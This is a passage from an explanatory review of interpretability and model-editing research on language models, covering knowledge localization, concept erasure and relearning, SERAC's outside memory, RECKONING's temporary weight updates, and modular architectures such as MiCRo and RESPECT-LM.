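Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, found a similar problem with knowledge neurons. For 77% of the facts they tested in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, all three localization methods showed little overlap between the neurons for different wordings of the same fact. Erasing the neurons for one wording of such a fact hardly carried over to the others (a score of 0.04 out of 1). Erasing the neurons for every wording raised that score to 0.40, but the score for preserving unrelated facts fell from 0.90 to 0.50,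 and perplexity on general text roughly doubled.

Chen and colleagues conclude that these neurons are tied to the question more than to the fact, which they call *query localization*. Some of the mismatch may instead come from imprecise localization methods, since even the facts they classed as consistent had average overlap scores below 0.2. Either way, neurons found with one wording don't reliably show where the model stores the fact.

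### Whether the knowledge comes back

If the removed weights carried the facts, a model without them should have trouble using those facts even after further training. Bayazit and colleagues tested this on CommonsenseQA, a set of five-choice questions. They trained masks to suppress the facts behind 363 test questions, removed the masked weights or neurons from GPT-2 small, and fine-tuned the remaining model on separate training questions. The table gives accuracy on the 363 questions, with changes in percentage points.

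| What fine-tuning could change | Intact model | Random weights removed | Neuron mask | Weight mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only a new answer layer | 37.2% | −3.2 | −6.6 | −14.4 |
| Small added components (LoRA) | 48.7% | −1.8 | +1.3 | −4.0 |
| All weights | 42.8% | +2.4 | +1.5 | −3.6 |

The best evidence for the subnetworks comes from fine-tuning the model after setting their weights to zero. When only a new answer layer could change, accuracy fell to 22.8%, barely above the 20% expected from guessing. Some of the loss remained even when every weight could change, including those set to zero. Bayazit and colleagues also trained masks on the facts behind only half of the questions, and accuracy on that half fell by an average of 3.6 points more than on the other half.

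But the effect shrinks as fine-tuning can change more of the model, and it is not entirely specific to the targeted facts. When all weights could change, accuracy fell by 5.1 points on the whole test set, more than on the questions that relied on those facts. After neuron masking, the model recovered completely under both of the more flexible kinds of fine-tuning, even though the neuron masks had removed more of the network. Evidently, suppression measured immediately after a removal can be temporary.

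In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) observed a larger recovery. They trained small language models to label names in text, then removed the half of the neurons most strongly associated with place names. In DistilBERT, the labeling score fell from 0.94 to 0.03, then returned to 0.92 after two passes through the training data. The concept reappeared mainly in earlier layers, often in neurons that had responded to similar words.

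This shows how easily a model can rebuild an ability, but not that the original survived, because the retraining supplied labeled examples of what Lo and colleagues had removed. Their method of choosing neurons was also unreliable. In DistilGPT2, removing random neurons reduced the score to 0.22, while removing the neurons their method selected as important reduced it only to 0.39.

In *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025) used a stricter test, in which the retraining text did not contain the answers. Their method, PISCES, removes a whole concept, such as Harry Potter or uranium. It uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that represents a model's internal numbers as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. PISCES selects the features that promote words related to the concept, finds the MLP weights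 that contain them most strongly, and edits those weights to suppress the features.

Across 11 concepts, PISCES left the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 with 14.3% of its original accuracy on questions about the target concept, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with 7.7%. On similar topics, such as *The Lord of the Rings* when the target was Harry Potter, the models kept 84.1% and 87.6% of their accuracy, respectively. The WordNet experiments lacked this kind of check on nearby knowledge.

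Retraining on related text then brought accuracy on the removed concepts back to 51.5% of its original level in Gemma and 65.4% in Llama. Since Gur-Arieh and colleagues had filtered out the answers, much of the knowledge had probably remained in the weights all along. Still, PISCES did much better than the four other methods they tested on Llama, where accuracy returned to between 93% and 103% of the original. (On Gemma, MEMIT resisted relearning about as well, but it had badly damaged the model's general knowledge.)

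These results are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues, who measured whether an edit works immediately, not whether it lasts. Targeting the features associated with a concept seems to make its removal more durable, though it does not yet erase the concept. In his 2023 talk, Bosselut said that interpretability research lacked this sort of practical benefit.

### How learned features change during training

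All of these experiments begin with a model that has finished its original training. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) instead tracked features as models trained. They used a *crosscoder*, a type of sparse autoencoder that learns one set of features for several checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training. This let them compare the same feature at different times.

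For each feature, they estimated how much setting it to zero would weaken the model's preference for a correct word over an incorrect one. They then calculated how that effect was distributed over three checkpoints:

share at checkpoint c = |effect at c| / sum of |effects| at all three checkpoints

In Pythia-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, they compared checkpoints after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens of training. A feature that detects the word "woman" had shares of 0.55, 0.10 and 0.34. A feature that detects prepositions had shares of 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99, so it mattered almost only at the last checkpoint.

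The task was subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "are" over "is" after a plural noun. After 128 million tokens, Pythia's accuracy was about 50%, which is chance. It rose to more than 90% after 4 billion tokens and then leveled off, but the features continued to change. Early features often responded to fragments such as "-ans" in "vans", while later ones responded to broader categories, such as nouns formed from verbs. A location found at one checkpoint may therefore be out of date at the next, even if the model's answers stay the same.

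Every task in the study concerns grammatical agreement, so it is unclear whether this applies to facts. The crosscoders also cover only one middle layer of each model, and they describe its internal representations, not the weights that produce them. The effects are estimates from gradients, which Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge do not strictly guarantee a causal relationship. Knowledge of facts may well develop differently. Subject–verb agreement appears in a large share of the sentences a model trains on, but a particular fact may appear only a few times, so the model has much less opportunity to replace an early, word-specific feature with a more general one.

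## Keeping changeable knowledge separate from the rest of the model

Edits to a model's weights affect other facts because different facts share internal representations, and the masks that suppress different sets of facts also overlap. A developer can avoid this by leaving the main weights alone and storing new facts elsewhere. The RippleEdits results support this approach, since putting a fact in the prompt worked better than the methods that changed the weights. Bosselut has co-written work on storing new facts in two other places, an outside memory and a temporary copy of the weights. His group has also studied how abilities are separated inside a model, though these abilities are much broader than knowing a particular fact.

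### SERAC: an outside memory

The five authors of MEND published SERAC a year later. By then, Mitchell and colleagues had come to suspect that a gradient contains too little information to determine how far an edit should reach. A network may rely on different weights for different questions, so the gradient for one question may reveal little about a distant question whose answer should also change. SERAC makes edits without using gradients at all:

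1. The developer adds the edit to a memory as plain text, for example "Who is the UK PM? Boris Johnson".
2. When a user asks a question, a *scope classifier* estimates, for each stored edit, the probability that the edit affects the answer.
3. If the highest of these probabilities is at least 0.5, a second language model, the *counterfactual model*, receives that edit together with the question and answers as if the edit were true.
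4. Otherwise, the original model answers as usual.

In its cheaper form, the classifier converts the edit and the question into two lists of numbers and measures the distance d between them. The probability is then

p(edit applies) = exp(−d²)

so the edit applies when d is below about 0.83. Suppose that a user asks, "True or false: Theresa May is the UK PM", and the distance to the stored edit is 0.5. The probability is 0.78, so the counterfactual model reads the edit and answers "False". If the user asks who the president of France is, the distance might be 2 and the probability 0.02. The question then goes to the original model, whose answer cannot have changed because its weights have not.

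Mitchell and colleagues trained the classifier and the counterfactual model separately, on example edits paired with questions that each edit should or should not affect. Neither needs access to the original model, so the same editor worked on T5 models of several sizes without retraining, whereas MEND has to be trained again for each model.

The table compares the two methods after ten simultaneous edits. The harder questions include true-or-false questions, questions about simple consequences of an edit, such as "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?", and unrelated questions that closely resemble the edit.

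| Test | Correct on affected questions: MEND | SERAC | Unaffected answers that changed: MEND | SERAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrased questions | 82.3% | 98.6% | 18.7% | 0.9% |
| Harder questions | 47.8% | 91.3% | 25.5% | 2.8% |
| Fact-checking | 59.8% | 87.7% | 2.1% | 5.1% |

In fact-checking, MEND changed fewer answers that the edits should have left alone, but its success was close to chance. SERAC can also follow edits that are not facts. After the edit "Topic: bananas. Sentiment: negative", a small chatbot that had said it loved bananas said they were too sweet. Mitchell and colleagues got similar results for vaccines and warn that an oppressive government could require companies to edit chatbots in this way to produce propaganda.

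SERAC's advantage grew with the number of edits. At 75 edits, its performance had barely dropped, while MEND changed unaffected answers at least as often as it corrected affected ones. The order of the edits doesn't affect SERAC, because each edit is only a new entry in a list. Storing edits this way avoids the collapse that Li and colleagues saw after many successive edits. It should also make an edit easy to undo, since the developer can delete the entry.

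But 75 edits is far fewer than the 10,000 that MEMIT handled in one batch, and the classifier has more chances to make a mistake as the memory grows. If each stored edit had a one-in-100,000 chance of wrongly matching an unrelated question, and these errors were independent, a classifier with 10,000 stored edits would wrongly match nearly 10% of such questions.

### Where SERAC fails

Most of SERAC's errors come from the classifier. It missed 14.5% of the harder questions that an edit should affect, whereas the counterfactual model answered only 1.3% incorrectly when it received them. The opposite mistake, sending an unrelated question to the counterfactual model, is serious because that model contains little information beyond the edit. It was right only 4.2% of the time on questions that closely resembled an edit but had nothing to do with it.

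In fact-checking, the classifier correctly rejected just 70.6% of the unrelated claims that resembled an edit. Many of these claims differ from the edit only in a number, such as 105,000 coronavirus deaths instead of 111,000, and the classifier may miss the difference because it represents each sentence as a single list of numbers. A slower classifier that processes the edit and the question together raised success on the harder questions from 92.1% to 98.3%.

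These tests barely cover consequences several steps away from an edit, as in the earlier question about the city where the UK's prime minister was born. If the classifier doesn't connect that question to the edit, the original model answers "Eastbourne", as though May were still in office. If it does, the counterfactual model has to supply Johnson's birthplace from its own weights, and in the question-answering tests that model was much smaller than the original. SERAC also retrieves only one edit per question, so it cannot combine two new facts, such as a change of prime minister and a later change in that person's spouse.

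Mitchell and colleagues tried having the original model answer with the retrieved edit in its prompt, but it succeeded on only 48.7% of rephrased questions and 27.8% of the harder ones. These figures seem to conflict with the RippleEdits results, but the model here was a T5 with 770 million parameters, fine-tuned to answer from memory. A newer model that makes better use of its prompt could probably replace the counterfactual model and draw on its own knowledge of Johnson's birthplace, though the classifier would still make mistakes.

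SERAC also leaves the old fact in the original model's weights. This does not matter much for an outdated prime minister, but anyone who could run the original model without SERAC might retrieve a leaked telephone number. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that the memory could grow without limit under continual editing. They suggest periodically training a copy of the original model to imitate the whole system and then emptying the memory. That would move the edits into the weights after all, along with any spillover the training caused.

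### RECKONING: a temporary copy of the weights

Chen, Weiss and colleagues (2023), in *RECKONING*, with Bosselut as last author, put new facts into the weights, but only for as long as a model needs them. The method copies the model's weights θ and takes a few gradient steps that make the supplied facts K more probable:

θₙ₊₁ = θₙ − α ∇L(θₙ, K)

Here L is the model's error in predicting the text of the facts, and α is the step size. The updated copy then answers the question without having the facts in its input. The update for the next set of facts starts from the original θ, so changes do not build up as they do with successive edits.

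Ordinary weights are not well suited to these temporary updates, so Chen and colleagues trained the starting weights, θ, to work with them. Each round of training made the temporary updates, tested the updated copy on a question, and adjusted θ to improve the answer. It also rewarded the copy for reproducing the relevant facts. PropMEND later applied the same principle to permanent edits by training on questions about a fact's consequences.

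RECKONING's main benefit was helping the model ignore irrelevant facts. In ProofWriter, a set of logic puzzles, a model might have to work out from rules about a cow, a dog and a rabbit whether the cow sees the rabbit. Given only the necessary facts, GPT-2 small averaged 99.7% with RECKONING and 99.4% when fine-tuned to use facts in its prompt. When Chen and colleagues added about seven irrelevant facts per question, the averages fell to 82.5% with RECKONING and 70.9% with prompting. RECKONING also did better on family-relationship puzzles that required six steps of reasoning, scoring 94.8% compared with 90.3%.

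On FOLIO, a set of logic problems based on real-world knowledge, the gain was much smaller, 54.9% against 53.3%. The puzzles also mostly concern invented characters and rules, so they test how well the model reasons from new facts but seldom require it to override something it learned earlier.

For a single question, RECKONING took 0.97 seconds with four gradient steps, about five times as long as reading the facts in the prompt. For 18 questions about the same facts, it was faster, at 1.48 seconds against 2.04, because it encoded the facts only once, while the prompted model had to process them again for every question. Chen and colleagues note that storing the prompted model's intermediate calculations would probably have reduced its time. Bosselut's group has since continued this line of work with PERK (2025), which EPFL's publication list describes as learning at test time for reasoning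 over long contexts.

### Separation inside the model

SERAC and RECKONING treat the main model as a single block. If a model already handled different kinds of processing in separate parts, a developer might be able to change one part without disturbing the others. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) looked for such parts with a method that neuroscientists use to find the brain's language areas. Bosselut and Martin Schrimpf jointly supervised the work.

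They gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words, and recorded the output of every unit in each layer. They defined the model's "language network" as the units whose values rose most for sentences compared with non-words. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 has 131,072 units in total, so the top 1% is about 1,300.

Removing even the top 0.125% of language units clearly reduced ten models' average scores on three sets of language tests, while removing as many random units had little effect. With the top 1% of its language units removed, Llama 3.1 continued "The quick brown fox" with "of An O of An O of", but it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog" when the same number of random units were removed instead.

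The same approach gave mixed results for other abilities. Only three of ten models had units that seemed specialized for demanding reasoning, and only four had units specialized for inferring what other people believe. The language units also weren't cleanly separate from other abilities. People with damage to the brain's language areas can often still do arithmetic, but AlKhamissi and colleagues point out that a model without its language units cannot understand any task given in words.

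A later study, *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026), found a clearer division. The researchers tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks in the domains of language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they estimated which neurons mattered most by comparing pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. The top 0.1% of neurons overlapped by 12.9% on average for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Disabling one task's neurons reduced accuracy by 25.9% on other tasks in its domain, but by only 2.5% on tasks in other domains.

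Disabling language neurons in this study reduced accuracy in the other domains by less than 0.5%, which seems at odds with the total breakdown in the earlier work. The results probably differ because the two teams removed different units. Those removed in the earlier work respond to any meaningful sentence and may be necessary for reading a question at all, whereas Han and colleagues selected neurons that affect particular choices, such as "is" or "are" after "the key".

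Model size may matter too. In GPT-2, Han and colleagues found only the broad split between language and everything else. Bayazit and colleagues searched for knowledge-critical subnetworks in GPT-2, and they might have found less entanglement in larger models. That is speculative, because none of the four domains concerns the recall of individual facts.

In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025) tried to build the division into the model. Their design, MiCRo, divides every layer of an existing model into four modules called *experts*, for language, logic, social reasoning and "world". At each layer, a *router* sends each word to one expert. In a question about splitting a restaurant bill with a friend who has lost his job, the numbers go mainly to the logic expert and the words about the friend go mainly to the social one.

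The *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* project page describes three stages of training. The experts first learn from a small set of examples chosen to give each one its specialty, and then the router learns to select among them while everything else stays fixed. Finally, the whole model trains on a large general set of instructions. The experts kept their specialties after this last stage. In versions with 1 and 3 billion parameters, removing the logic expert greatly lowered scores on two mathematics tests, while removing the social expert slightly raised them. On broader tests, some groups of questions depended on one expert and others drew on several.

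AlKhamissi and colleagues modeled the fourth expert on a brain network that is active in remembering, daydreaming and imagining the future, and they intended it to help with long stories and sequences of events. EPFL's article on MiCRo calls this expert "world knowledge", but its weights would still hold many facts together, because both EPFL projects separate broad functions rather than individual facts. An engineer who wanted to update the model's knowledge of who is prime minister would face the same problem of spillover inside that expert, though perhaps with less risk to the model's arithmetic.

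### RESPECT-LM: separating language from knowledge

RESPECT-LM, Bosselut's European project on multilingual models, aims for a separation closer to the one required for editing. It has a 1.5 million euro grant from the European Research Council, according to Petersen. CORDIS describes the project's premise: methods for transferring grammar between languages will not work as well for regional and cultural knowledge, which can differ even between similar languages.

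The project's algorithms for finding and adapting knowledge would run while a model is answering a question, as RECKONING does. A second part of the project would develop modular designs that separate language from knowledge during pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from general text. MiCRo, by contrast, starts from a model that is already pretrained. RESPECT-LM will also produce new tests of regional knowledge, for which Bosselut's group had already published a benchmark, INCLUDE (2025).

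The project has no identifiable results yet, and EPFL's publication list does not connect any paper with it. The closest 2026 paper in subject is ConLID, a method for identifying a text's language, including languages with little written data. It is not designed to separate language from knowledge.

The project description does not mention model editing, so any lesson for editing is an inference. If a model kept a fact separate from the languages that express it, one correction might take effect in all of them. That would address a problem found by Verma and colleagues, that edits made in English often failed in Hindi and Urdu. The separation alone would not protect one fact from an edit to another, because both would still be in the knowledge part of the model. The model would also need to distinguish corrections that apply everywhere, such as the name of a new prime minister, from those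 that apply only locally, such as how people in one region celebrate a holiday.
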